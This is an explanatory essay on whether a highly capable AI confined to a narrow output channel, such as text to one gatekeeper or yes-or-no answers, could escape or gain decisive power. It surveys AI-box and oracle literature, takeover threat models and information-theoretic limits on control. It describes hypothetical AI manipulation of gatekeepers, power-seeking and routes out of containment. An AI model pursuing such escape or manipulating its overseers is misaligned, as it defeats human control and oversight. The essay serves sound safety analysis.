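# Whether a Sufficiently Capable AI Can Gain Power Through Any Output Channel

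## What the argument says and where it came from

The any-channel argument is that, past some level of capability, an artificial intelligence (AI) system can gain power through whatever output its makers allow it, however narrow. The best-known statement of it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he wrote that a system with high enough cognitive powers, "given any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", would have little difficulty reaching overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure.

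Bandwidth means how much information a channel carries in a given time, and Yudkowsky put no figure on "medium". Elsewhere in the essay he required less. In one passage he wrote that the danger lies in any system that is smart enough to treat people as "manipulable machinery" and has a two-way channel to them, authorised or not. In another he wrote that producing outputs people look at is probably enough for a system much smarter than they are, especially if somebody trained it on terabytes of internet text. That last version does not require a reply or any particular bandwidth.

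In Yudkowsky's usual illustration, the system emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the products, which form the first stage of a factory for molecular machines. He offers this as a lower bound, because he thinks a smarter planner would find something better. But the system starts with internet access and some way to pay or persuade strangers, so even if every step worked, the example would support the general claim only for channels that give the system fairly broad access.

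### Channels, capability, affordances and power

Suppose a company keeps an AI system on a machine with no network connection. The system is allowed only to send text to one employee. She reads it at a terminal, can type back, and decides what to do about it.

The text is the system's *output channel*, a route by which its outputs affect the world. Other systems have other channels, such as payments or code that a server runs. Unplanned routes also count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that a computer might generate radio signals through the pattern of activity in its circuits, and that anyone who studies its power consumption is receiving information from it. The isolated machine and its restricted channel together form an *AI box*, and the employee is the *gatekeeper*. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, described an AI box as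 a set of protocols constraining how the AI can interact with the world.

*Capability* is what a system can work out or do with given means. *Affordances* are the access, tools, permissions and contacts that people have given it. A system can have a capability without the affordances to use it. The system in the example might be capable of finding a flaw in the company's payroll software but have no way to exploit it, because nothing connects it to payroll. *Power* is the ability to bring about chosen changes in the world, including against opposition. The boxed system starts with very little power, since nothing happens if the employee ignores it.

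According to the any-channel argument, this starting position is unstable. The employee has an email account, a login, perhaps a small budget, and colleagues who trust her. If the system's text leads her to run a script or place an order, the system has gained some of her ability to act, and each gain may help with the next. Sceptics reply that every step takes time and meets checks, and that the world reacts in ways no planner foresees. Both sides can agree that intelligence helps, but they disagree about how much access a system can gain through text, and how much power it can gain through that access, before something stops it.

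Power also comes in degrees. A system that gets the employee to order a second server has gained a little. Yudkowsky's claim is about a system gaining enough power to defeat all of humanity, and a demonstration of the small gain is weak evidence that the large one is possible.

### From the locked house to "Alice"

The idea predates Yudkowsky. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge responded to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who held that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use a superhuman system's results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he thought, they would surely come up with "helpful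 advice" that happened to set them free.

At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge did not address the drawback for the prisoner, who must wait nearly two years if the masters take one minute to answer a message. Speed gives the prisoner much more time to prepare between messages, but it does not make the masters reply sooner or act faster on what they read.

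In 2002 Yudkowsky shifted the argument's emphasis from speed to persuasion. In a short dialogue he wrote, one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers. The other replies that securing the box makes no difference, because "Humans are not secure" and a mind that thinks faster and better than a person can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. To support this, Yudkowsky played the AI in role-playing games and reported persuading a gatekeeper to let him out.

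Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for such games, under which the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it. A gatekeeper who merely accepts a complicated blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device has not lost, although Yudkowsky noted that a real AI could obviously use such a thing to get loose. The 2002 dispute was therefore about release, a narrower question than the later argument's concern with power. A system might gain a good deal of power while everyone involved believes it is still in its box.

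In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a more elaborate box, a simulated world in which researchers would develop AI and from which nothing could escape. He called this ideal a "leakproof" singularity and argued that it is impossible, or at least pointless, because observing the simulation lets information out and a system that nobody observes is useless. He thought a far-superhuman system in communication with people would get out if that was its aim, since it could work out from human psychology which messages would win it access. Chalmers therefore wanted designers to limit what flows in as well, including human texts. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when he thought containment was more likely to work.

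Two years later, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied the *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. This is close to the company's system in the example, and it is the design many people propose first when they hear about the problem. Armstrong and his colleagues reviewed various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges".

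Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. He discussed restricting a system to low-bandwidth text, or even to single-bit answers to yes-or-no questions. He considered routing output through a human gatekeeper a useful extra precaution, but not a guarantee. He thought a superintelligence's power would come almost entirely from its intelligence rather than its physical abilities, and that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough for it to reach the point where it could build its own physical machinery.

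*Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, excerpts a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same group, records a more practical complaint from the science writer Brian Clegg, who felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to cutting the system's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This is a good remedy for a system that runs on one known machine and that somebody has reason to suspect, but it is less effective if the system has already copied itself elsewhere or if everybody likes its advice.

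The most recent major statement of the argument comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In an online supplement to the book, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. Its owners hope to get miraculous new technology through her, but this requires her to carry out many actions that she does not fully understand. They write that Alice then serves as the AI's arms and legs.

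Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with no effect on the world is safe but useless, and that its owners give up that safety as soon as they start using it. No one has to trick Alice into disobeying her instructions, because her instructions are to follow the system's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that readers often mistake this argument for a narrower claim about manipulating paranoid gatekeepers, though they do think a smart enough system could do that.

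This version is more robust than the one from 2002 because it holds even if a gatekeeper can't be persuaded. But it depends on what the owners want. If the company in the example wants summaries of its invoices, the employee can compare them with the invoices and understand everything she does as a result. The Alice argument applies when the company wants something that nobody there could have produced or fully checked.

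### What depends on the answer

If the any-channel argument holds, capability alone determines when an AI system becomes dangerous. A company could disconnect the system from the network, refuse it a bank account and let only one person read its output, but above the critical level of capability these restrictions would reduce the risk very little. Safety would have to come from the system's aims, or from not building it. If the argument fails, the danger also depends on the system's permissions. Two copies of the same model could then carry very different risks depending on what each can reach, and a cautious owner could keep using a highly capable system for a long time by tightly limiting its access.

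The timing matters because of what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", the first time a mistake would be fatal to everyone. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties this vague phrase to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AI tries. Before any system has such an advantage, people can survive one with bad aims, because its attempt would fail and they could learn from it. After that, their survival depends on what the system chooses to do. Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know when that point has come. There may be no sharp threshold, but a series of systems that are each more likely to succeed than the last.

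Carlsmith notes that none of this makes failure certain. People have got difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, usually by practising in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough. He thinks the core of the worry is that such practice may not carry over to AI, for instance because a system might work against its developers' attempts to learn its motives.

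A decisive strategic advantage is relative to everyone else. Carlsmith therefore does not assume that any single AI must one day hold one, and he thinks people should work to prevent it by keeping power widely distributed and defences strong. He distinguishes four cases:

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- **Coordination:** a set of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
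- **Short-term correlation:** a set of agents would disempower humanity if they all sought power within a fairly short period, even without coordinating.
- **Long-term correlation:** the same, over a longer period, which gives people more time to notice and correct each attempt.

Carlsmith considers the unilateral case avoidable in principle. The coordination case is harder, since the obvious defence against one superhuman agent is to employ others, and those others might join it. Permissions could matter here even if the any-channel argument is right about a single system and its reader. If a thousand companies each ran a model behind one employee's terminal, those models couldn't communicate directly with one another. Carlsmith mentions that a lack of unmonitored channels might keep agents from coordinating, though he doubts it would stop highly superintelligent ones.

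He also expects the safety case for many near-term systems (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) to rest on claims that the AI could not do some harmful thing even if it tried. Anyone who stakes survival on such a claim is making a critical try with respect to it. "It can only send text to one person" is one reason for believing such a claim, and the any-channel argument is meant to show that it is a bad reason past some level of capability.

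### From isolated systems to connected agents

Almost nobody now builds the boxed AI that the early debate assumed. Sceptics used to say that no developer would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares look back on fifteen years of this debate and call the idea of labs keeping advanced AI in a box "rather quaint". Developers connect their models to the internet and let them run code, within limits that regularly fail. The machines used for training are also online, although the models do not get internet access during training. Smaller firms attach each new model to every tool they can find.

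Developers give AI systems access to outside tools mostly for commercial reasons. An assistant earns more if it can read a customer's email and search the web, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect any developer who held back to lose ground to a more reckless one. Today's leading models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and online accounts. In the running example, this is like the company giving the system the employee's login and asking it to do her job.

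Chalmers also wanted to keep human texts away from a confined system, but current models learn from an immense quantity of them. In July 2002, Colin Hales suggested on a mailing list that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been confined in the first place. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, mostly agreed, but he predicted that people would still propose training an AI with outside exposure and boxing it afterwards. A text-only chatbot trained on the web more or less fits that proposal.

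A connected agent can do far more than produce text, so nobody needs to settle whether text alone would be enough for it to gain power. The any-channel argument now matters mainly when a company becomes worried about its agent and wants to restrict it. The company can revoke the agent's login and network connection and limit it to displaying text on one employee's screen. In Yudkowsky's view, this helps only while the system is still fairly weak.

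## The argument, premise by premise

The company's decision to limit its agent to text on one screen will protect it only if the any-channel argument fails somewhere. The argument's defenders seldom number its premises, but it needs five:

1. Any output that people or machines use changes the world.
2. A capable system can choose outputs whose effects include more access for itself.
3. Each gain in access makes the next one easier.
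4. The people who check the outputs cannot reliably recognise the harmful ones.
5. Some level of capability that developers can actually reach makes this process succeed.

In the company's case, the employee reads a report on late invoices and changes a payment schedule, so the output has affected what the company does. A different report might have led her to hand over the supplier database. With the database, the system could write better reports, and her manager might then ask for a terminal too. Neither of them notices that some of the advice mainly serves the system.

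That story uses the first four premises, and it could easily stop at the manager's terminal. The argument depends mostly on premise 5. That premise nearly states the whole conclusion, and the others are reasons for believing it.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that an AI that can only answer questions can still affect the world through its answers. They illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. When investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke built this effect into the simulation,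 so it shows how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, but not how strongly real forecasts do so.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes an oracle as a system that can influence the world only through its user. The word "use" in premise 1 therefore matters, because everything the oracle achieves depends on what that user is able and willing to do.

### Whether the system seeks power

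The premises are all about what a system can do. Predicting disaster also requires assuming that the system would seek power, which is a separate question with its own literature. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, hypothesizes that, by default, suitably intelligent agents that plan strategically will have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps with whatever else they are pursuing.

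Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that in some mathematical models of decision-making the best policy tends to keep options open or gather power. But they note that these results depend on the models' assumptions and do not show that trained systems will follow such policies. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, grant for the sake of argument that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they doubt that such systems will be the only powerful ones in several key fields, which they think would be necessary for humans to lose control.

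One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes a system's motive to manipulate readers without limiting its ability to do so. People normally read the answer, but only after they have shut the system down without rewarding it. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, the answer goes instead to an automatic scorer, which later compares it with what happened and rewards accuracy. The system can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. Its output channel is as wide as before, and it may still be able to write a manipulative answer. The design needs a scorer that the system can't corrupt and questions that a machine can eventually mark.

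Suppose from here on that the system would take power if it could.

### Some influence, growing influence and decisive power

People who say an AI can "gain power" through text may mean one of three things. A system has *some influence* if its outputs change what somebody does. It has *growing influence* if it repeatedly uses that influence to gain more access. It has *decisive power* if it can get its way even when everyone else tries to stop it.

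Evidence of some influence is easy to find. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that news aggregators are already very weak manipulative oracles, since they keep users by showing them stories that fit their existing views. But changing what a million people read does not give an aggregator control of a bank account, and its success with readers is not evidence that it could gain one.

Growing influence is harder to show, but even a clear case of it would be poor evidence of decisive power. A system whose access grows usually has people's cooperation, or at least their inattention. To have decisive power, it must keep succeeding after people have noticed and turned against it, when they can use the police, rival AI systems and control of the electricity supply to stop it.

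One of Carlsmith's six premises is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended, high-impact ways. He suggests counting more than a trillion dollars in total damage as high impact. Another premise is that this power-seeking will scale to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity. Someone could accept the first of these premises and reject the second. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that all six premises would prove true by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

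Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route into more steps. A hazardous process must have real effects, those effects must spread widely, intervention must fail, a catastrophe must follow, and attempts to recover must fail too. They insist that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one does not automatically support the whole pathway.

A popular shortcut is to argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so a cleverer machine would control the fate of humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. A large advantage in intelligence therefore doesn't always bring much power over the less intelligent party.

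The weaker conclusions still matter, because a system with growing influence inside one bank or ministry could do enormous harm without coming close to defeating humanity.

### One level for every channel, or a level for each

The word "any" in the argument's name hides another ambiguity. Compare "every lock has a key that opens it" with "one key opens every lock". The any-channel argument has two readings that differ in the same way:

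- **Weaker reading:** for every channel, some level of capability suffices.
- **Stronger reading:** one level of capability suffices for every channel.

Let W(c, k) mean that a system with capability k can gain decisive power through channel c. If ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some", the weaker reading is ∀c ∃k W(c, k) and the stronger one is ∃k ∀c W(c, k). They differ only in the order of ∀c and ∃k.

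The stronger reading implies the weaker, but not the reverse. Suppose that each time the company halves the width of a channel, the level of capability needed to exploit it doubles. Then for every channel there is some level that suffices, but no single level suffices for all channels, because the company can always halve the width again. Narrowing the channel would therefore always add some safety, whereas under the stronger reading it adds none once the AI's capability is above a certain level.

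The two readings are closer in practice than they look. A real company chooses from a finite list of channels. If each channel on the list has a level of capability that suffices for it, and extra capability never hurts, then the highest of those levels suffices for the whole list. The company needs to know how high that level is.

On either reading, the level might lie beyond anything that people can build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several possible ceilings on progress. Even an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computing, and even an optimal neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence that the same computing power could support. Premise 5 therefore has to claim that the level is attainable, and reordering the quantifiers cannot establish this engineering claim.

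#### A system that answers yes or no

Now suppose the employee asks a single question, whether the total on an invoice is correct, and the system may only answer yes or no. Greater capability can help the system choose between these two outputs, but it can't add a third. If neither answer would lead to more access, no level of capability will help, so even the weaker reading is false for this channel.

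Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the single yes-or-no question as the extreme case of a safe design, since neither answer is at all likely to get the system released. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky similarly concedes that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, where a careful player can always force a draw. The argument therefore fails if it covers literally any channel, and its defenders must restrict it to channels that allow a wider range of outputs.

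An AI's room to gain power depends on the questions it is asked as well as the answers it can give. Even a system limited to yes-or-no answers could be asked, "Should we connect you to the network?" The danger in that case is that people have already agreed to follow its answer.

A limit on message length may also fail when researchers ask more than one question. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that researchers consider any message of up to five bits safe, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. The researchers might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, and the combined message could be dangerous even if each half were harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, so that neither oracle can gain reward from what the other adds later. This works only for questions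 that people can break into parts and check separately.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) cites Bostrom for the view that even minimal communication channels cannot fully guarantee safety. This claim is much weaker than the claim that a clever enough system could take over the world through such a channel, and it could be true even if the invoice question is harmless in practice.

#### A system that writes long reports

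The case is different if the employee asks for a fifty-page plan to reorganise the company. The number of possible plans is astronomical, and some of them would probably lead her managers to hand over a great deal of power. It is unclear whether the system could find such a plan, given what it knows about its readers, and whether those readers would notice what the system was doing. Extra capability clearly helps with this search, whereas in the invoice case there was nothing to search for.

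Armstrong and O'Rourke's model does not cover how an oracle would find an output that eventually leads to its release. They stipulate that at least one such output exists, and they treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent. These assumptions are sensible for testing their safety designs under the worst conditions, but they are not evidence that such an output exists for a real set of readers.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that the AI has to find only one brilliant strategy that works, so sceptics would have to show that every candidate strategy would fail. This objection holds against anyone who calls a takeover impossible. But even if a winning strategy exists, the AI must identify it in advance or survive its failed attempts. A defender who says that one level of capability suffices for every channel must also defend a universal claim.

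### Yudkowsky's three versions

Items 2, 3 and 10 of the numbered list in Yudkowsky's essay come closest to the any-channel argument, and they make different claims.

Item 2, the medium-bandwidth passage, has the structure of the stronger reading. Yudkowsky first fixes the system's cognitive powers and then varies the channel, though only within a class that presumably excludes the invoice question. He expects the system to win decisive power easily through any channel in that class.

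The item leaves open whether developers can build such a system. Yudkowsky argues in item 1 that they can, citing AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He thinks the theoretical limits on how much a mind can learn from limited evidence are very high. AlphaZero shows that human skill is not an upper limit, but Go is a favourable case because, as Barak and Edelman note, a program can return to an earlier position in a game and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world.

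Item 3 is about which systems are dangerous enough that a first mistake would be fatal. Yudkowsky gives five examples, in which a "nanosystem" means working molecular machinery:

| Item 3 | What the system is smart enough to do | Access involved |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Build a nanosystem | Its owners have explicitly authorised it to build one |
| (b) | Build a nanosystem, and get onto the internet without permission | It pays a person to put the ingredients together |
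| (c) | Get onto the internet without permission, and build something smarter than itself | It uses the machines it can hack |
| (d) | Treat humans as manipulable machinery | Any two-way channel with humans, authorised or not |
| (e) | Improve itself enough to do (b) or (d) | None stated beyond what (b) or (d) requires |

Yudkowsky joins these conditions with "or", so a system is dangerous as soon as it meets the easiest of them. Only the case of manipulable humans is a version of the any-channel argument. In the authorised case the owners hand over the means, and two of the others depend on breaking into the internet. Much of item 3 would therefore still hold even if a critic proved that no AI could ever manipulate a careful reader. And if a company gave an AI free use of a laboratory and disaster followed, we would learn very little about a system confined to text.

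The parenthetical remark in item 10, about outputs that people merely look at, covers the widest range of channels of the three passages. It is also the most hedged, because of the word "probably", and its conclusion is weaker. Such a system "poses a threat" and can find its way out of "the causal systems that are humans", which sounds more like escape than conquest. Yudkowsky no doubt expects conquest to follow, but combining the channel from item 10 with the certainty and conclusion of item 2 produces a stronger claim than either passage contains.

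In item 10, Yudkowsky also refers to a dangerous level of "intelligence*capability", where the asterisk means multiplication. His example of a capability is being able to produce outputs that people look at, which is closer to what other writers call an affordance. Taken literally, the formula makes a system dangerous when its intelligence multiplied by its access exceeds some threshold, so a system with half the access would need twice the intelligence to reach it. This gives the weaker reading, in which every channel has its own dangerous level of intelligence. The stronger reading follows only if every useful system must have some minimum amount of access, and Yudkowsky may mean to set such a minimum with the phrase "any realistic level of capability".

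He probably did not mean the asterisk so precisely, and the formula gives the wrong answer for the invoice question, where no amount of intelligence makes up for a missing option. Sienicki and Sienicki choose not to multiply such factors because they think doing so would hide important differences between mechanisms. They consider autonomy, persistence and strategic competence as well as capability and access, and leave open how the five combine.

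### Where critics attack

Sceptics about persuasion and prediction dispute premise 2, the claim that a system can pick outputs that win it more access. Barak and Edelman compare the task to getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child, where a large advantage in intelligence helps surprisingly little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right about forecasting, a system will struggle to choose outputs for their distant effects.

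Their prediction about persuasion weakens the argument less, because an employee who follows the system's advice as part of her job does not think she is acting against her own interest. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends planning for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances.

Designers of restricted oracles also challenge premise 2, but through engineering. They try to remove every dangerous output from the list the system may choose from. This is the most direct answer to the argument when someone can write such a list, but it is of little help when a company needs long, open-ended output such as a fifty-page plan.

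Critics who stress friction dispute premise 3, that each gain makes the next one easier. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) identifies experiments as a bottleneck and argues that a fast takeoff requires several conditions to hold at once. A system might think of a thousand hypotheses in a minute and then wait weeks for a laboratory to test one. If each gain is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, no matter how many follow.

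These are good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by a boxed system, but weaker reasons to doubt a slow one. Friction gives people time, which helps only if someone uses it to check for signs of trouble.

People who are optimistic about checking an AI's outputs reject premise 4. Barak and Edelman cite a theme of theoretical computer science, that verifying a solution is easier than finding it. They infer that even a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier. Yudkowsky replies that an output's real consequences depend on a huge and partly unknown world, so nobody can predict them by inspecting the output. This dispute depends largely on whether an output can be both useful and checkable.

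Other critics doubt premise 5 because they doubt that intelligence can confer so much power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in open-ended domains, and that computation alone is unlikely to confer near-omniscient power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise notes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Both points seem right, but a system does not need to know everything to outmanoeuvre one company, or perhaps many governments. The critics would have to show that the returns diminish before a system becomes that capable.

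Barak and Edelman raise a more promising objection to premise 5. They argue that a power-seeking AI would have to overcome people who have AI systems of their own, not the unaided people of today. The level of capability sufficient for decisive power would then rise as the defenders' tools improved. A boxed system that could fool the employee working alone might fail if she had a second AI checking its reports, provided that the second AI was on her side.

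## How much influence fits through a narrow channel

Whatever Yudkowsky meant by a "medium-bandwidth" channel, the bits in a particular kind of output are easy to count. The count shows how many different things a system could say but not how much any of them would matter, and arguments about boxed AI often confuse the two.

### Counting bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One bit selects between two options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so twenty bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,048,576. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, which is about 13.3 bits for a four-digit PIN.

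A channel's *capacity* is the most information it can carry per use, on average. Noise reduces it. Suppose the employee reads yes-or-no answers off a faulty screen that shows the wrong word 11% of the time. The screen's capacity is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the error rate, which is half a bit per answer at 11%. A long message would need at least twice as many answers as on a screen that made no errors. If the screen were wrong half the time, its capacity would be zero, because she could learn nothing about the word the system sent from the word she saw.

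Ordinary prose carries much less information than its length suggests, because a reader can guess many of the letters. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured this by asking a person to guess a text one letter at a time. When the person knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses needed, Shannon calculated that each character, counting spaces, carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. At his average of 4.5 letters per word, plus a space, a 1,000-word text has about 5,500 characters and carries between 3,300 and 7,150 bits.

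Later measurements roughly agree. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites a 2019 guessing experiment that gave 1.22 bits per character for English, which would put the same text at 6,710 bits. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used language models to do the guessing. Its estimates were within Shannon's range at 100 characters of context and kept decreasing slowly out to about 10,000 characters. Shannon's upper figure is therefore probably too high for a text of this length, but "several thousand bits" is about right.

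A system limited to 3,300 bits can still choose among more texts than anyone could list, a number with 994 digits. The size of the channel therefore hardly constrains a system that writes reports.

A slow channel can also carry a lot of information if people leave it open. An employee who asks one yes-or-no question a minute for eight hours receives up to 480 bits a day. At that rate, she would need at least one to two working weeks to extract a 1,000-word report. The system would be almost useless to her as a writer, and she would still end up with as much information as if she had let it write freely.

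### One bit and a failing bank

Suppose a finance minister asks an oracle whether to rescue a failing bank. If the oracle says yes, the treasury will lend the bank £20 billion tonight, and if it says no, the bank will not open in the morning. The answer carries at most one bit, the same as an answer about whether an invoice adds up. A channel's capacity depends on how many signals the sender can choose between and how reliably they arrive, not on the consequences.

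The minister supplied the money, the legal authority and the officials waiting by their phones. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* measures steering by how improbable it is that a random choice would give an outcome at least as good, by the steerer's own preferences, and converts that improbability into bits. If the oracle gets the better of two outcomes, it has done one bit of steering compared with a coin toss. A random arrangement of money and people would be extremely unlikely to produce an orderly rescue, so the rescue took many bits of steering, but the minister's staff had done nearly all of that steering before the oracle answered. Similarly, the 13 bits in a PIN can empty an account only because a bank has built a machine that pays out when someone types them.

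A narrow channel does limit how finely the system can steer. An oracle whose goal is to have the bank rescued on terms that favour one particular creditor can't specify those terms by saying yes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, only one of which can happen, and the system can send one of two messages. Whatever effects the messages have, the system's chance of getting its target outcome, averaged over all 1,000 possible targets, is at most 2 in 1,000. In general, the limit is the number of messages divided by the number of outcomes.

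This does restrict power, if power means being able to bring about whichever changes one chooses. It protects much less against a system with a single fixed aim, because one of the two options may happen to serve that aim. When the minister writes the options, she determines whether that can happen and how much is at stake. The yes-or-no system that checks invoices would have a great deal of influence if a government consulted it on every large loan.

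Follow-up questions weaken the restriction. In the game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer determines what the player asks next, and twenty answers can lead to any of about a million endpoints. An employee who asks whether a supplier is honest, then whether to replace it, then whether a certain rival would do, lets the system steer her much more precisely than a single answer would, though only towards outcomes her questions might lead to.

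### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a general measure of control based on channel capacity. They started from the idea that it is usually better to have more options. Players of the board game Othello, for example, improved when they learned to value the number of moves open to them. But counting moves is too crude, since several moves may lead to the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated an agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor readings as the signal received. The agent's *empowerment* is the capacity of that channel:

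𝔈 = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I(A; S) is their *mutual information*, the average number of bits that S provides about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions.

When every action has one definite result, the formula becomes very simple. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a later introduction also titled *Empowerment*, show that it reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. They illustrate this with an agent in a maze that can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. If it walks into a wall, it does not move. For a single step, the values are:

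| Where the agent stands | Squares it can end up on | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| At a dead end | 2 | 1 |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 |

The agent has the same five actions in every row. In two steps on open floor, it can take 25 different action sequences but end on only 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits.

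Like the walls, the employee limits what the boxed system can bring about. If the system can display four messages and she responds to two of them in the same way, it can produce three different results. Its empowerment is then 1.58 bits, provided it later finds out which result occurred. If she ignores the screen, the system's empowerment is zero, however many messages it can display.

Klyubin and colleagues count only control whose effects the agent can perceive. In their example, a neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you won't know you have that control if you never perceive the effect. By this definition, a system that never learns what became of its report has no empowerment, even if the report bankrupts the company. The definition makes sense for studying how animals adapt, but it is a dangerous way to judge whether a one-way channel is safe.

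*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) instead measures the capacity from actions to the whole course of later events. It is about how much power people keep when AI systems assist them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. The paper proves that an agent that can reliably attain many different goals must have a high capacity. The reverse doesn't hold, because the capacity may all lie in things that have no bearing on any goal. A system that sets 1,000 black or white pixels on a screensaver has 1,000 bits of capacity, but most people would worry more about a system with one bit that decides whether to connect itself to the network.

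Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider a control panel rewired so that every attempt to reach a goal produces the wrong outcome. The panel still transmits as much information as before, because an observer who knew the wiring could work out which goal the user was pursuing. In simulations of random environments, their measures of capacity and success were correlated, but the two ranked the same state best only about half the time. High capacity is therefore poor evidence that a system can attain any goal, though low capacity is good evidence that it cannot attain many different ones.

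*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate empowerment in AI agents, tested on text games and then applied to web browsing and tool use. In one game, an agent stuck between two squares scored very low, an agent with an open route scored higher, and one that could push boxes aside scored higher still. Across the environments, the estimates correlated strongly with how well agents did at their tasks. But the method measures the influence of the actions agents actually took, while the original definition uses the maximum influence they could have had. An agent that held back would therefore score low even if it could do much more.

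### What observation adds to control

Chalmers wanted to limit what flows into a box as well as what flows out. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a bound on how much that inflow can be worth. They describe control as reducing *entropy*, which is uncertainty measured in bits. Before a controller acts, a system might be in any of many states, and good control leaves it in one of a few. If ΔH is the reduction in entropy, their result is:

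ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C)

A controller can reduce a system's entropy by at most the largest reduction it could achieve without observing the system, plus I(X; C). Here X is the system's initial state, C is the controller's state, which determines its action, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between them. Each bit of information the controller gains by observing the system therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

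The smallest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, it can't reduce the uncertainty, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. A controller that can see the switch can make sure it ends up off by flipping it only when it is on, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty.

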